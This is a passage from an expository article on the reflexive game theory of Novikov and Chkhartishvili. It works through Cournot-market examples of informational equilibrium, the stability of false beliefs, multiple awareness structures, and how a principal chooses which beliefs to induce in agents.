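Ariel Rubinstein's email game is the best-known case in which very deep beliefs decide the outcome. Two players each choose A, which is safe, or B, which pays off only if circumstances are favourable and both players choose it. A player who chooses B alone loses more than a joint success would bring. Only player 1 learns whether circumstances are favourable. Usually they are not, and she chooses A. When they are, her computer automatically emails player 2's computer, which automatically confirms, the first computer confirms the confirmation, and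 so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

The reasoning goes up one message at a time:

- If player 2 has received nothing, circumstances are probably unfavourable, so he chooses A.
- If player 1 has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost or the reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can only get lost if her message arrived. So player 2 has probably received nothing and will choose A. Since choosing B alone costs more than success would bring, she chooses A too.
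- If player 2 has sent one reply and received no answer, the same argument applies to him, and so on.

After twenty messages, both players know that circumstances are favourable, and each knows that the other knows it, to many levels, but they still choose A. If the favourable circumstances were common knowledge, choosing B together would be an equilibrium.

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz later generalised this point. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to something the others might do, which is in turn a best response to something, and so on without end. As Novikov summarises their result, if the set of possible payoffs is rich enough, then for any rationalizable action, a small change in higher-order beliefs can make it the only rationalizable one. In the plug example, both designs are rationalizable. But suppose a phantom fifty levels down believes in a state of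 nature in which A is best whatever the others do. This phantom chooses A, so the agent that imagines it chooses A, and so on up the chain to the real firm. If the phantom believed the same of B, the firm would choose B.

Novikov accepts that these results point the opposite way from his school's, but argues that the two don't contradict each other because they hold under different conditions, stationary mappings in one case and rich payoffs and infinite depth in the other. He lists the exact boundary between them as an open problem.

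The Moscow bound also addresses a different question, namely which actions are possible when beliefs vary, while the email game addresses whether a particular agent's action changes when only its deepest beliefs do. Both answers can hold in the same market. If a third firm joins the market and the payoff rule stays the same, each firm's best response is half of what remains after subtracting both rivals' outputs from θ. For θ between 6 and 12, beliefs of depth two again yield every output from 0 to 6, and deeper beliefs add no others. If it is common knowledge that θ is 12, each firm produces 3.

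Now suppose that firm 1's beliefs are right for the first hundred levels and that the phantoms at the next level believe that 6 is common knowledge. Those phantoms produce 1½ each. The agents one level up expect two rivals at 1½ and produce (12 − 3)/2 = 4½. The agents above them expect two rivals at 4½ and produce 1½. Output keeps alternating between these two values up to firm 1, which produces 1½. If its beliefs were right for only 99 levels, it would produce 4½. With one rival, the effect of the error would halve at each level and be far too small to notice by the time it reached firm 1, but with two rivals it doesn't shrink.

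In a two-agent example from Novikov, errors grow as they pass up through the levels of belief. Agent 1's action at each step follows from its action two levels down by the rule x → 4θx(1 − x), a standard example of chaos. If θ is 1 at every level except the bottom, where it is slightly lower, the error roughly doubles with each step until the real agent's action has no visible connection to it.

### How deep people actually go

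Experiments suggest that few people reason this far. In the "11–20" game, each player names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus a bonus of 20 for naming exactly one less than the opponent. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20, someone who expects 20 names 19, and so on. Novikov reports results for 108 participants, of whom 30% named 18, 32% named 17 and only 20% named anything lower. His survey cites an estimate that the average depth of reasoning in most games is close to 1.5. These experiments concern strategic reflexion, so they don't test informational equilibrium directly, but they cast doubt on the assumption that a real agent can solve its phantoms' game exactly.

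In the models built on such experiments, as Novikov and colleagues describe them, the chain of reasoning ends with an agent of rank 0, who in most versions picks at random. In a regular awareness structure, it ends with phantoms who play a Nash equilibrium. With two firms and a known demand of 12, this makes little difference. If the rank-0 rival picks a number between 0 and 6 at random, the firm that expects this produces 4½, the firm that expects 4½ produces 3¾, and further steps bring the output closer to the equilibrium of 4. With three firms, the effect of what a firm assumes about the last agents in the chain does not shrink with each step, so the two kinds of model can predict quite different outputs from the same beliefs about demand.

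## When does a false belief survive what agents observe?

The two firms that each heard the rumour about the other produce 5 apiece and expect a price of 5, but the price turns out to be 2. The definition of informational equilibrium covers a single round, so it doesn't specify what they will do next month. If instead everyone knows that demand is 12, both firms produce 4 in the Nash equilibrium. The price is the 4 they expected, and neither has a reason to change however often they repeat the game. Novikov and Chkhartishvili call this property "self-sustained" and attribute it to all the agents' beliefs being right. In an informational equilibrium some beliefs may be wrong, and whether one round reveals this depends on what the agents observe.

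### The observation function

In their 2004 book, Novikov and Chkhartishvili add an observation function for each agent to the description of the game. The function wᵢ(θ, x₁, …, xₙ) takes the true state of nature and all agents' actions and gives what agent i sees at the end of the round. An agent may see everything, only the price, its own profit or its rivals' outputs, or nothing, in which case the function is constant. The observation functions are common knowledge, so each agent knows what kind of thing the others see.

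Agent i sees what it expected if

wᵢ(θᵢ, xᵢ₁, …, xᵢ, …, xᵢₙ) = wᵢ(θ, x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ).

The left side is what the agent expects to see, given its belief about θ and the actions it expects from the others, and the right side is what it actually sees. *Stability of information equilibrium in reflexive games* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2005) defines an equilibrium as stable if every participant, real or phantom, observes exactly the result it expected.

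A phantom sees whatever the agent imagining it thinks it will see. Phantom 12 expects to see w₂(θ₁₂, x₁₂₁, x₁₂), while firm 1 thinks phantom 12 will see w₂(θ₁, x₁, x₁₂). For the belief to survive, these two values must be equal, and the same condition applies at every deeper level. The number of different conditions never exceeds the complexity of the awareness structure, so a finite structure needs only a finite check.

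In the market, a firm that chooses its best response, (θ − x)/2 against a rival's output of x, always expects a price equal to its own output, so it is surprised whenever the actual price differs from that output. The table applies this check to the six earlier situations and to a new one, in which both firms take a demand of 9 to be common knowledge. True demand is 12 in every case.

| Situation | Outputs | Price | Who is surprised by the rival's output? | Who is surprised by the price? |
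|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand is common knowledge | 4 and 4 | 4 | Nobody | Nobody |
| The firms openly disagree | 6 and 0 | 6 | Nobody | Firm 2 |
| Firm 2 is wrong and firm 1 knows it | 5 and 2 | 5 | Firm 2 | Firm 2 |
| Firm 2 is wrong and firm 1 has no idea | 4 and 2 | 6 | Both | Both |
| Firm 1 has heard the rumour | 5 and 4 | 3 | Both | Both |
| Each has heard the rumour about the other | 5 and 5 | 2 | Both | Both |
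| Both take 9 to be common knowledge | 3 and 3 | 6 | Nobody | Both |

### Why phantoms count

Checking only the real firms is not enough to tell whether a false belief will survive, even though an agent that sees just what it expected has no obvious reason to change its action. Suppose both firms see only the price. Demand is 12, and firm 2 believes this is common knowledge, so it produces 4. Firm 1 thinks that demand is 10 and that firm 2 takes 6 to be common knowledge. It therefore expects firm 2 to produce 2, and produces (10 − 2)/2 = 4 itself. The price is 12 − 4 − 4 = 4, as both firms expected. Firm 1's two errors cancel out, because demand and firm 2's output are each 2 higher than it thinks.

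But firm 1 believes that firm 2 expected a price of 2 and has just seen 4. Firm 1 will therefore expect firm 2 to revise its belief and produce more next time, so firm 1 will produce less than 4. Outputs change even though neither real firm saw anything unexpected. The condition on phantom 12 rules this case out.

Novikov and Chkhartishvili introduce the condition with a game in which player 1 knows the state of nature and knows that player 2 is wrong about it. Player 1 gets the payoff of 2 it expected, while player 2 expected 2 but gets 0. Player 2 then works out the true state and changes its action, which forces player 1 to change its action too.

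In a market where both firms see the price, few false beliefs survive if the condition must hold at every level. Each real firm's output must equal the price, and each phantom must produce as much as the agent that imagines it. All outputs are then 4, which is possible only if every belief about demand is 12.

### True and false equilibria

The shared belief in 9 survives if the firms see only each other's output. Each produces 3 and expects the other to produce 3. Each is also right about what the other believes, so the phantoms' expectations are met too, and the equilibrium is stable. Novikov and Chkhartishvili call a stable equilibrium true if the same actions would still be an equilibrium under common knowledge of the true state, and false otherwise. This one is false, because the best response to 3 would then be 4½.

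If the firms also see the price, they find that it is 6 where they expected 3, and a demand of 9 can't produce that price when each firm has made 3 units. The equilibrium breaks down, though stability alone doesn't determine what the firms will believe instead. The two versions of the market differ only in what the firms see. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (2022) makes the related point that, when players learn, we should expect two versions of a game to lead to the same outcomes only if they give the players the same feedback as well as the same best responses.

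The firms gain from their mistake, each earning 18 instead of the 16 it would earn if both knew the truth. Their total output of 6 is what a single owner of both firms would choose. However, the example depends on the firms never learning their own price or profit, which is a strong assumption.

In a two-player game from the 2004 book, a false belief survives what the players observe. In the true state, both players earn 2 if both choose action 1, and both earn 1 if both choose action 2. If they choose differently, the player who chose action 2 earns 3 and the other earns 0, so action 2 is better whatever the other player does. But both players believe it is common knowledge that they are in another state, where action 1 is always better. They both choose action 1 and earn 2 each, whereas they would earn 1 each if they knew the truth. Both choosing action 1 also gives each player 2 in the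 state they believe in, so they can't discover the error from each other's actions and their own earnings.

Feedback can also be limited for ordinary reasons. The two workers in the earlier example are paid only if they jointly reach a norm of 10, and each will do up to 7 units for the payment. They learn only whether it arrives. Suppose each believes that the norm is 6, that the other thinks it is 5, and that both know they disagree. Each then expects the other to do nothing, since 6 units are more than enough for somebody who believes in a norm of 5. Each does 6 units, so the total is 12 and the payment arrives. Each worker still believes that they did the whole job alone and that the other knows it. Novikov and Chkhartishvili note this kind of outcome in their model. The equilibrium is false because a worker who knew the norm and the other's effort would do only 4 units.

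A true equilibrium can also rest on false beliefs. One of Novikov and Chkhartishvili's examples, with numbers filled in, amounts to a market of three firms where everybody knows that demand is 16. Firm 1 produces at no cost, and firms 2 and 3 have a cost of 4 per unit. Each of firms 2 and 3 thinks it is common knowledge that both of its rivals have a cost of 2, and firm 1 knows that they think so. The outputs are 6, 2 and 2. Firm 2 expected each rival to produce 4, but it sees only their total, which is 8 as it expected. The outputs are the same as they would be if all costs were common knowledge.

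### What agents can still get wrong when they see every action

Novikov and Chkhartishvili prove a general result for cases like this, in which agents are uncertain about each other's types, such as their costs, but know their own. If each agent's payoff depends only on its type, its action and some feature of the others' actions that it observes, such as their total, then every stable equilibrium is true. In a stable equilibrium, each agent is right about that feature as well as its own type, so its action is a best response to the facts.

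The result is different when agents are uncertain about θ, which affects all of them and which they can misjudge. Novikov and Chkhartishvili assume that every agent sees all the actions, and that two different beliefs about θ never lead an agent to the same best response in the same circumstances. The market example meets the second assumption when demand is between 6 and 12 and outputs are at most 6. They show that an equilibrium is then stable exactly when every agent is right, at every level, about what the others believe. A firm that was wrong about a rival's belief would see the rival produce an unexpected output. This is why neither the firms that openly disagree nor the firms that share the belief in 9 are surprised when they see only outputs.

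The 2004 book adds a corollary that false equilibria are impossible under these assumptions. The corollary is wrong as stated, because the market with outputs of 3 and 3 meets the assumptions and has a false equilibrium, as does the book's own two-player game. The theorem implies that agents are right about each other, but they can all be wrong about θ together. The corollary holds in the version with types, where no agent can be wrong about its own payoff.

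When agents can see every action, a false belief about an agent's type can last only if the agent's action would also be a best response for the type that others ascribe to it. If each action fits only one type, the types must be common knowledge. In the three-firm market, firm 2 would see outputs of 6 and 2 instead of the 4 and 4 it expected, and would have to give up its beliefs. False beliefs can persist when several types would act alike. For example, when a principal divides a limited resource according to the agents' requests, some agents get as much as they want and others get less. Novikov and Chkhartishvili find that false beliefs can last only about the agents who get less than they want, and that everyone receives the same share as under full knowledge.

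Whether false equilibria are possible therefore varies across the school's applied models. Novikov's lecture slides list 18 of these models, and in four, including those of contests and corruption, only true stable equilibria are possible even though the agents may hold false beliefs. Outside the Moscow institute, Algazin and Algazina (2016), in *True and false information equilibrium in the model of trading system*, studied the question in a network of dealers who buy from one manufacturer and misjudge each other.

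### Self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium

Western game theorists reached the same subject by studying learning. In a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept associated with Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 1993 work, each player does the best it can given its beliefs about how the others play. Those beliefs may be wrong as long as nothing the player observes refutes them. In his 2026 survey, Novikov accepts that stability works the same way, with the observation function in place of the Western literature's feedback function.

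He also points out that a self-confirming equilibrium must, by definition, fit what agents observe, while an informational equilibrium can be unstable and still count as an equilibrium. This suits their different purposes, since a self-confirming equilibrium describes a state in which learning might stop, and an informational equilibrium describes what agents do given their current beliefs. A ministry that needs lower output for one month gets it even if the price firms see afterwards contradicts their beliefs.

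The beliefs also differ. In a self-confirming equilibrium they concern the other players' strategies, while in the Moscow theory they form a tree, from which one derives what each phantom would do. This requires more of the agents' reasoning. The firm that thought demand was 10 and its rival's output 2 saw the price it expected, so its observations did not refute its belief. The belief fails only because the firm attributes to its rival a belief that the price refutes. Novikov considers the closest Western counterpart to be rationalizable conjectural equilibrium, in which beliefs must fit both the observations and the assumption that the others are rational.

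Berk–Nash equilibrium, developed by Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, goes further in explaining why people stay wrong. Its agents choose among a limited set of models of the world, which may not include the true one. They settle on the model that best fits the true distribution of outcomes, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose both firms see each other's output and the price, which fluctuates at random around 12 − x₁ − x₂. Neither firm considers an average demand above 9 possible. The data point to 12 month after month, but 9 fits best among the values the firms consider, so they keep believing in 9 and producing 3 each. The Moscow condition fails here because the price contradicts the firms' expectations, yet the outputs of 3 and 3 are a Berk–Nash equilibrium. According to Novikov, a Berk–Nash belief lasts because it explains the data better than the alternatives the agent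 admits, whereas a belief in a reflexive game lasts because the data do not contradict it. He adds that related work on learning with a wrong model shows how an overconfident agent can blame its failures on outside causes and move ever further from its best action.

### Where the belief came from

The Moscow theory takes the awareness structure as given, so it does not explain how agents form their starting beliefs. This is a gap because those beliefs can decide the outcome. In the market where firms see only outputs, if both firms take the same value of θ, anywhere from 6 to 12, to be common knowledge, the equilibrium is stable and each firm produces a third of that value. Each firm's stable output can therefore be anything from 2 to 4, depending on the starting belief.

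Novikov concedes that "the mechanism of structure formation is not modeled". He and Chkhartishvili had already set the question aside in 2004 because they treat information as the object of control and not as the means. They assume that the principal can create any awareness structure from some given set, and study what follows. This assumption is reasonable for working out which beliefs a principal would want its agents to hold, but it helps much less in predicting whether agents will believe a particular message, or which errors they will make when nobody is steering them.

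Novikov's partial reply draws on the later models, in which an agent considers several possibilities and drops those its observations contradict. He suggests that the natural candidate for a stable structure is one that observation leaves unchanged, and that this corresponds to the set of beliefs consistent with observation in a self-confirming equilibrium. On this account, belief is tied more closely to experience than in the point-type theory.

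In an example from Chkhartishvili's lectures, an agent choosing action x receives θx − x²/2, so its best action equals the average value it expects for θ, which may be 1, 3 or 7 with equal probability. A principal who knows θ tells the agent which values remain possible, and the agent later sees the result of its action. If θ is 1, the result would contradict the message "3 or 7". The message "1 or 7" leads the agent to choose 4, where a fully informed agent would choose 1, and Chkhartishvili counts this as stable control because the result does not contradict the message. But the result reveals that θ is 1, so the agent drops 7 from its list and will not choose 4 again. The agent's beliefs therefore fail Novikov's stricter test. Under either test, observation removes possibilities from a list the agent already had, and the model does not explain why the agent believed the principal's list.

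## What happens when agents see something they did not expect?

Two firms that both wrongly believe demand is 9 expect a price of 3. If the price is 6 instead, a firm that sees only the price might conclude that demand is 12 and its rival produced 3, as expected, that demand is 9 and its rival produced nothing, or that demand is 10 and its rival produced 1. The firm can work out from the price only that demand minus its rival's output is 9.

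A point-type structure contains no second-best belief for the firm to fall back on. It also doesn't specify what the firm should now think about its rival, which has seen the same price and has the same problem. Chkhartishvili addressed this in his 2008 paper on how awareness structures change when agents repeat a game and see unexpected actions or payoffs. He gave each agent a list of possibilities instead of a single belief.

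### Lists of possible worlds

In a multiple awareness structure, each agent has a list of possible worlds. A world consists of a state of nature and one version of each agent, where a version is an agent with particular beliefs. The versions in the real world are the real agents, and the others are phantoms. In his lecture slides, Chkhartishvili sets three conditions:

- An agent is present in every world on its own list, with the beliefs it actually has. This does the work of the self-awareness axiom.
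- A chain connects every world and every version to the real world. An agent in the real world considers some world possible, an agent in that world considers another one possible, and so on.
- Every version has at least one world on its list.

If every list has exactly one world, the structure is point-type.

For each action, an agent considers the lowest payoff it could get in any world on its list, and it picks the action whose lowest payoff is highest. In an informational equilibrium, every version does this, given what the other versions do in each world. The rule needs no probabilities, but it makes agents very cautious, since a single bad world on the list, however far-fetched, can determine the choice.

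After each round, every version deletes the worlds in which it would have seen something else. If a version belongs to several worlds that would have shown it different things, it splits into copies, one for each observation. Finally, any world or version no longer connected to the real world drops out.

Suppose demand is 12, and it is common knowledge that neither firm knows whether it is 9 or 12. Profit is always lower if demand is 9, so both firms plan for 9 and produce 3. (If they gave the two values equal odds and maximised expected profit, they would produce 3½.) So far they act just like firms that are certain of 9. But when they see a price of 6, they rule out a demand of 9, which would have made the price 3. Each knows that the other has done the same, so both produce 4 from then on.

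Now suppose that only firm 1 sees the price, and both firms know this. The structure then contains two versions of firm 1, one that saw a price of 6 and knows demand is 12, and one that saw 3 and knows demand is 9. The second version is a phantom, but it stays in the structure because firm 2 can't rule it out. Next month firm 2 again plans for the worst case and produces 3. Firm 1 produces 4½ and earns 20¼, while firm 2 earns 13½. If firm 2 can see firm 1's output, it learns that firm 1 saw 6, because the phantom would have produced 3. Both firms then produce 4 in the third month.

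Chkhartishvili's slides include a puzzle in which each agent learns only by hearing that the other doesn't know the answer. A host thinks of two numbers from 1 to 9 and tells player 1 their sum and player 2 their product. The first seven times he asks for the numbers, both players say they don't know. The eighth time, one of them answers. Players lose a point for a wrong answer and nothing for staying silent, so under the worst-case rule a player answers only when just one pair of numbers is still possible.

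The first "don't know" from both players eliminates every pair whose sum or product no other pair shares. Of the 45 pairs, 16 remain connected to the real pair through shared sums or products. Each further round removes one more: first (2, 2), then (1, 4), (2, 3), (1, 6), (3, 4) and (2, 6). After seven rounds, (4, 4) is the only pair left with a sum of 8, so player 1 names it.

Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how knowledge changes, already used this kind of deletion. According to Novikov, the main difference is that in the logic new information comes from outside, while here the agents produce it through their own equilibrium actions. One therefore has to solve the game before updating the structure.

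### When agents do not know who is taking part

Multiple structures still assume that everyone knows who the agents are. But a firm that sees a surprisingly high price might wonder whether it has a rival at all. *Generalized multiple information structure* (Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili, 2024) allows for this by giving each world its own set of agents, which can be larger or smaller than the real one. The structures are either interval, where agents judge each action by its worst case, or probabilistic, where they attach probabilities to the worlds and maximise their expected payoff.

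Suppose both firms are certain that demand is 9, but neither knows whether the other exists. A firm with no rival would produce 4½. Each firm plans for the worst case, which is that it has a rival, and so produces 3. Demand is really 12, so the price is 6, which is what a lone firm would see after producing 3 if demand were 9. Each firm therefore rules out the world in which it has a rival. Next month each produces 4½ and expects a price of 4½, but the price is 3. Both firms applied the rule correctly, but they went from being unsure whether they had a rival to being wrongly certain that they had none.

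Novikov reports the school's own example of a child and a bus on the same road. There are three possible worlds: only the bus is there, only the child is there, or both are, which is the actual case. The driver and the child each know of their own presence but not of the other's until the driver sounds the horn.

| | Worlds the driver considers possible | Worlds the child considers possible |
|---|---|---|
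| Before the horn | Bus only; bus and child | Child only; bus and child |
| After the horn | Bus only; bus and child | Bus and child |

The horn acts as a public announcement that there is a bus, which rules out the "child only" world for everyone. The child now knows that both are on the road. The driver still doesn't know whether there is a child, but he knows that any child on the road has learned of the bus.

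The example has no payoffs, so suppose that going ahead is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a collision is worth −10, and that each thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the other is there. Without the horn, going ahead is worth at least 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 to each, so both go and collide. After the horn, the child knows that the bus is there and that the driver will go, and so waits. Under the worst-case rule, one of them would wait even without the horn, because neither would risk a collision that they couldn't rule out.

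### Ignorance and error

The driver and the child are ignorant but not mistaken, since both consider the real world possible. The firms that were certain of a demand of 9 were mistaken, since neither considered a world with a demand of 12 possible. Fedyanin and Chkhartishvili call a structure regular if every agent considers possible every world in which it is present. In a regular structure, no real agent can hold a false belief, though it may be unsure about many things.

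In his dissertation *Модели информационных процессов в рефлексивном управлении активными сетевыми структурами* ("Models of Informational Processes in the Reflexive Control of Active Network Structures"), Fedyanin (2025) proves that regular structures are equivalent to Kripke structures of the logic S5. A Kripke structure is a set of worlds, with links for each agent between the worlds it cannot tell apart. S5 is a standard logic of knowledge in which whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows what it does and doesn't know.

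Fedyanin converts a regular structure by removing the agents from the graph and directly linking the worlds they connected. In the bus example, this gives a row of three worlds before the horn sounds. The driver's link joins "bus only" to "bus and child", and the child's link joins "bus and child" to "child only". The horn cuts off "child only".

The equivalence lets the school use results about S5, but it also means that regular structures describe knowledge in the same way as existing logic. The school adds payoffs and an equilibrium. For structures with false beliefs, Novikov conjectures a similar match with KD45, a logic in which beliefs can be false.

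Fedyanin also shows how quickly the number of structures grows. In a network of a million agents, the second level of beliefs has 10¹² entries and the third has 10¹⁸. If each entry can take only two values, there are 2 to the power of 10¹⁸ structures. Even with ten agents, the third level alone has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with 302 digits. The growth is doubly exponential because the number of entries grows exponentially with depth and the number of structures grows exponentially with the number of entries.

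A principal therefore can't find the best structure by trying them all. Faster methods may still exist for particular cases, and Fedyanin lists some ways to simplify the problem, such as grouping agents into coalitions or limiting their rationality.

### When no world is left

In a regular structure, the deletion rule always leaves at least one world on a real agent's list, because whatever the agent sees happens in the real world and so can't delete that world. But the school's false equilibria, and any control by deception, require agents with false beliefs, and for them the rule can fail. The firm that took a demand of 9 for common knowledge has only one world on its list, and seeing a price of 6 deletes it. An empty list has no worst case, so the theory no longer predicts what the firm will produce. Novikov acknowledges that this case "requires separate rules" and names updating on events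 of probability zero and growing awareness as Western counterparts.

Bayes' rule has the same problem as deletion, because it divides by the probability that the agent gave to what it has seen, which here is zero. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, avoids dividing by zero by supposing that players make every possible mistake with a tiny probability. One applies Bayes' rule and then lets that probability shrink to zero. Since the mistakes are in the players' actions and not in the state of nature, the firm would conclude that demand is 9 and that its rival produced nothing by mistake. It would then expect the rival to go back to 3, and would keep producing 3 itself, however many times it saw a price of 6.

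Some epistemic logicians rank worlds by plausibility instead, an approach Fedyanin mentions in his review of the field. When an observation rules out the most plausible worlds, the agent moves to the most plausible of those that remain. A firm that finds high demand more plausible than a missing rival will conclude that demand is 12 and produce 4 next month. With the opposite ranking, it will conclude that it is alone and produce 4½. This method works whenever the ranking includes a world that fits the observation, but the modeller has to choose the ranking before the surprise.

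Theories of unawareness deal with agents who cannot conceive of some possibility. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, represent such a player as acting on a game tree with some branches missing. She may move to a fuller tree as play goes on, and the modeller specifies in advance what she can conceive of at each point. Foo and Schipper found that a player might "make up" past events if she could not otherwise explain how she got where she is. A firm would do much the same if it couldn't imagine a demand above 9 and therefore invented a rival that had produced nothing. Foo and Schipper add a condition that rules out such delusions, because the theorem they set out to prove fails without it.

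Discoveries also make it harder to define an equilibrium. According to *Self-confirming Games* (2017), some games with unawareness have no equilibrium at which learning could stop, because playing the game changes what the players are aware of. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) solves this by requiring that each player's awareness stay constant along the path of play. Even then, player 1 may believe that player 2's awareness is changing, so the paper suggests also requiring players to believe that each other's awareness is constant. This resembles the Moscow condition that phantoms, too, must see what they expect.

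Novikov treats unawareness as a separate subject, because a firm that is wrong about demand can still conceive of the true value. This suggests a simple repair. When an agent's list becomes empty, it could go back to all the states of nature it can conceive of and take every world that fits what it saw. For the firm, those are the worlds with demand between 9 and 12 and a rival's output between 0 and 3.

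If the firm expects its rival to produce the same amount again, its best response is 4½ in all of these worlds, so it doesn't need to choose among them. If both firms reason this way every month, their outputs go from 3 to 4½, 3¾ and 4⅛, and approach 4, the equilibrium under the true demand. But each firm keeps expecting its rival's output to stay the same, even though the rival is adjusting too. A rule that kept the tree of beliefs would also have to determine what phantom 12 concludes from the price, what phantom 121 concludes, and so on. Novikov's survey doesn't provide such a rule.

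## How does a principal choose which beliefs to create?

A principal has to compare the awareness structures it can create in the agents, based on what the agents would do under each. This comparison holds for only one round unless the agents' later observations match their beliefs, because the theory has no general rule for what agents conclude after a surprise.

In their 2004 book, Novikov and Chkhartishvili split the work into three stages. The principal first finds out how the informational equilibrium depends on the awareness structure, which the authors expect to be the most laborious part. It then picks the best structure, allowing for the cost of creating it. Finally, it examines the properties of its choice, such as whether the equilibrium is stable and how many levels of belief the principal has to influence.

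### The control problem

The 2014 survey by Novikov and Chkhartishvili states the second stage in terms of three objects:

- ℑ is the set of awareness structures that the principal can create and that have at least one equilibrium.
- Ψ(I) is the set of equilibrium actions of the real agents under the structure I.
- Φ(x, I) is the principal's payoff when the agents choose the actions x. It also depends on I, because some beliefs cost more to create than others.

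If every structure has a single equilibrium, the principal picks the I that gives the highest Φ. Suppose the ministry in the two-firm market wants less output and can publish any forecast F from 6 to 12, while true demand is 12. (The market figures in this section are this reference's own illustration.) If both firms take F to be common knowledge, each produces F/3, so total output falls by ⅔ for each unit by which the forecast understates demand. If the ministry's payoff falls by k for each unit of understatement and by 1 for each unit of output, understating demand raises its payoff when k is below ⅔, and the ministry should publish 6, the lowest forecast available.

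When a structure has several equilibria, the principal needs a view about which one the agents will reach. Under the hypothesis of benevolence, it assumes they will choose the one it likes best, and solves

max over I in ℑ of [max over x in Ψ(I) of Φ(x, I)].

Under the principle of the maximal guaranteed result, it prepares for the worst one, and solves

max over I in ℑ of [min over x in Ψ(I) of Φ(x, I)].

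Novikov says that his school assumes benevolence by default and uses the guaranteed result when the principal can't rely on it.

In the example of two workers who are paid only if they jointly reach a norm of 10, a principal who assumes benevolence expects 10 units when the norm is common knowledge, while one who wants a guarantee expects none. Under the false beliefs described earlier, the only equilibrium is for each worker to do 6 units and think they did the whole job alone, so the principal can count on 12.

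Chkhartishvili's lecture slides give the general result for such payments. If a combination of efforts meets the norm and has each worker doing some work but less than their limit, the principal can make it the only equilibrium by choosing a suitable awareness structure, and that equilibrium is stable. These two workers are each willing to do up to 7 units, so their total can come close to 14, whereas under common knowledge of the norm no equilibrium total exceeds 10.

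The principal can also start from the actions it wants and look for beliefs that produce them. Novikov and Chkhartishvili call this the inverse problem, and it often has many solutions. To get firm 1 to produce 3 units in the market, the principal can persuade it that a demand of 9 is common knowledge, that demand is 10½ and firm 2 openly believes it is 12, or that demand is 8 and firm 2 takes a demand of 6 to be common knowledge. The principal can choose whichever belief is cheapest to create or easiest for the firm to accept.

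The attainability set collects all the actions for which the inverse problem has a solution. It doesn't depend on the principal's goal, so it measures what anyone with that power over beliefs could bring about. Under benevolence, it is enough that some structure has the desired actions among its equilibria. For a guarantee, some structure must have them as its only equilibrium. (The 2014 survey words the second condition as there being only one structure that produces the actions. This looks like a slip, since that structure might have a worse equilibrium too.)

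### Three kinds of message

Novikov lists informational regulation (a message about θ, the same for everybody or different for each agent), reflexive control (a message about others' beliefs), and the active forecast (a prediction of something that depends on both θ and the agents' own actions, such as a price). Novikov and Chkhartishvili wrote a short book about active forecasts in 2002.

Chkhartishvili's slides specify the awareness structure that each message creates. An agent that hears only a value of θ believes that value is common knowledge. An agent that hears a value of θ and a value for its rival's belief thinks the rival believes the second value is common knowledge. In the two-firm market, messages with values between 6 and 12 then have the following effects.

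| Message to firm 1 | Output of firm 1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is θ₁ | θ₁/3 | 2 to 4 |
| Demand is θ₁, and firm 2 believes it is θ₁₂ | θ₁/2 − θ₁₂/6 | 1 to 5 |
| The same, and both firms know they disagree | (2θ₁ − θ₁₂)/3 | 0 to 6 |

The formula in the second row is firm 1's best response to a rival that produces θ₁₂/3. The message in the last row adds a statement about what firm 2 knows of firm 1's belief, which widens the range again.

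An active forecast requires the agents to work backwards. If the ministry forecasts a price of 3, the firms look for a level of demand at which their equilibrium would lead to that price. When both know θ, the price is θ/3, so they infer that demand is 9 and produce 3 each. Demand is actually 12, so the price is 12 − 6 = 6. A forecast of z leads to a price of 12 − 2z, so only a forecast of 4 comes true. In this market, an active forecast has the same effect as a message about θ, because each price corresponds to one level of demand. When several levels would lead to the same forecast, the agents can't tell which to believe.

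In the newer models, agents may not know who is taking part, so the principal can also influence their beliefs about that. It can announce a participant, hide one, or invent one. A firm that is alone in the market and knows that demand is 12 produces 6, but it produces 4 if the ministry convinces it that it has a rival. Novikov notes that auction theorists call this device a shill bid, which an organiser places in the name of a bidder who doesn't exist.

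### What the principal can achieve in the two-firm market

Suppose the principal can set every belief of both firms, at every level, to any value from 6 to 12. The attainability set then depends on whether the equilibrium must be stable and on what the firms see.

If the outcome need not be stable, the message in the last row of the table is enough. It can lead a firm to any output from 0 to 6, and no belief leads a firm to produce outside that range. The principal can send firm 2 a separate message, so the attainability set is the whole square of output pairs from 0 to 6. At one corner, each firm produces 6, total output is 12 and the price is zero. At the opposite corner, neither firm produces anything because each expects the other to flood the market.

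Now suppose that each firm sees the other's output and that the equilibrium must be stable. Firm 1 then produces its best response to what firm 2 really does, x₁ = (θ₁ − x₂)/2, which means that θ₁ = 2x₁ + x₂. Likewise, θ₂ = x₁ + 2x₂. Both beliefs must lie between 6 and 12, so

6 ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 12 and 6 ≤ x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 12.

These inequalities define a quadrilateral that covers a third of the square. The principal can reach every point in it by having the firms openly believe the corresponding θ₁ and θ₂, since each firm is then right about what the other will do. The corners are (2, 2), where both firms believe 6; (6, 0), where firm 1 believes 12 and firm 2 believes 6; (4, 4), where both believe 12; and (0, 6), where firm 1 believes 6 and firm 2 believes 12. Adding the two equations gives a total output of (θ₁ + θ₂)/3, which ranges from 4 to 8.

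If the firms also see the price, only (4, 4) is left. Firm i expects a price of θᵢ − x₁ − x₂ and sees 12 − x₁ − x₂. The two prices are equal only if θᵢ = 12, so both firms must know the true demand.

| What the firms see | Attainable outputs | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, if stability is not required | Any pair from 0 to 6 | 0 to 12 |
| Each other's output, stability required | The quadrilateral | 4 to 8 |
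| Each other's output and the price, stability required | (4, 4) | 8 |

How much a principal loses by requiring stability depends on what it wants. A ministry that wants as little output as possible gets 0 in the first case, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. One that wants as much as possible gets 12 in the first case and 8 in the other two, the same as it would get by telling the truth. A principal that wants firm 1 to earn as much as possible loses nothing when the firms see each other's output, because its target of (6, 0), where firm 1 earns 36, is a corner of both the square and the quadrilateral.

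### Stable control

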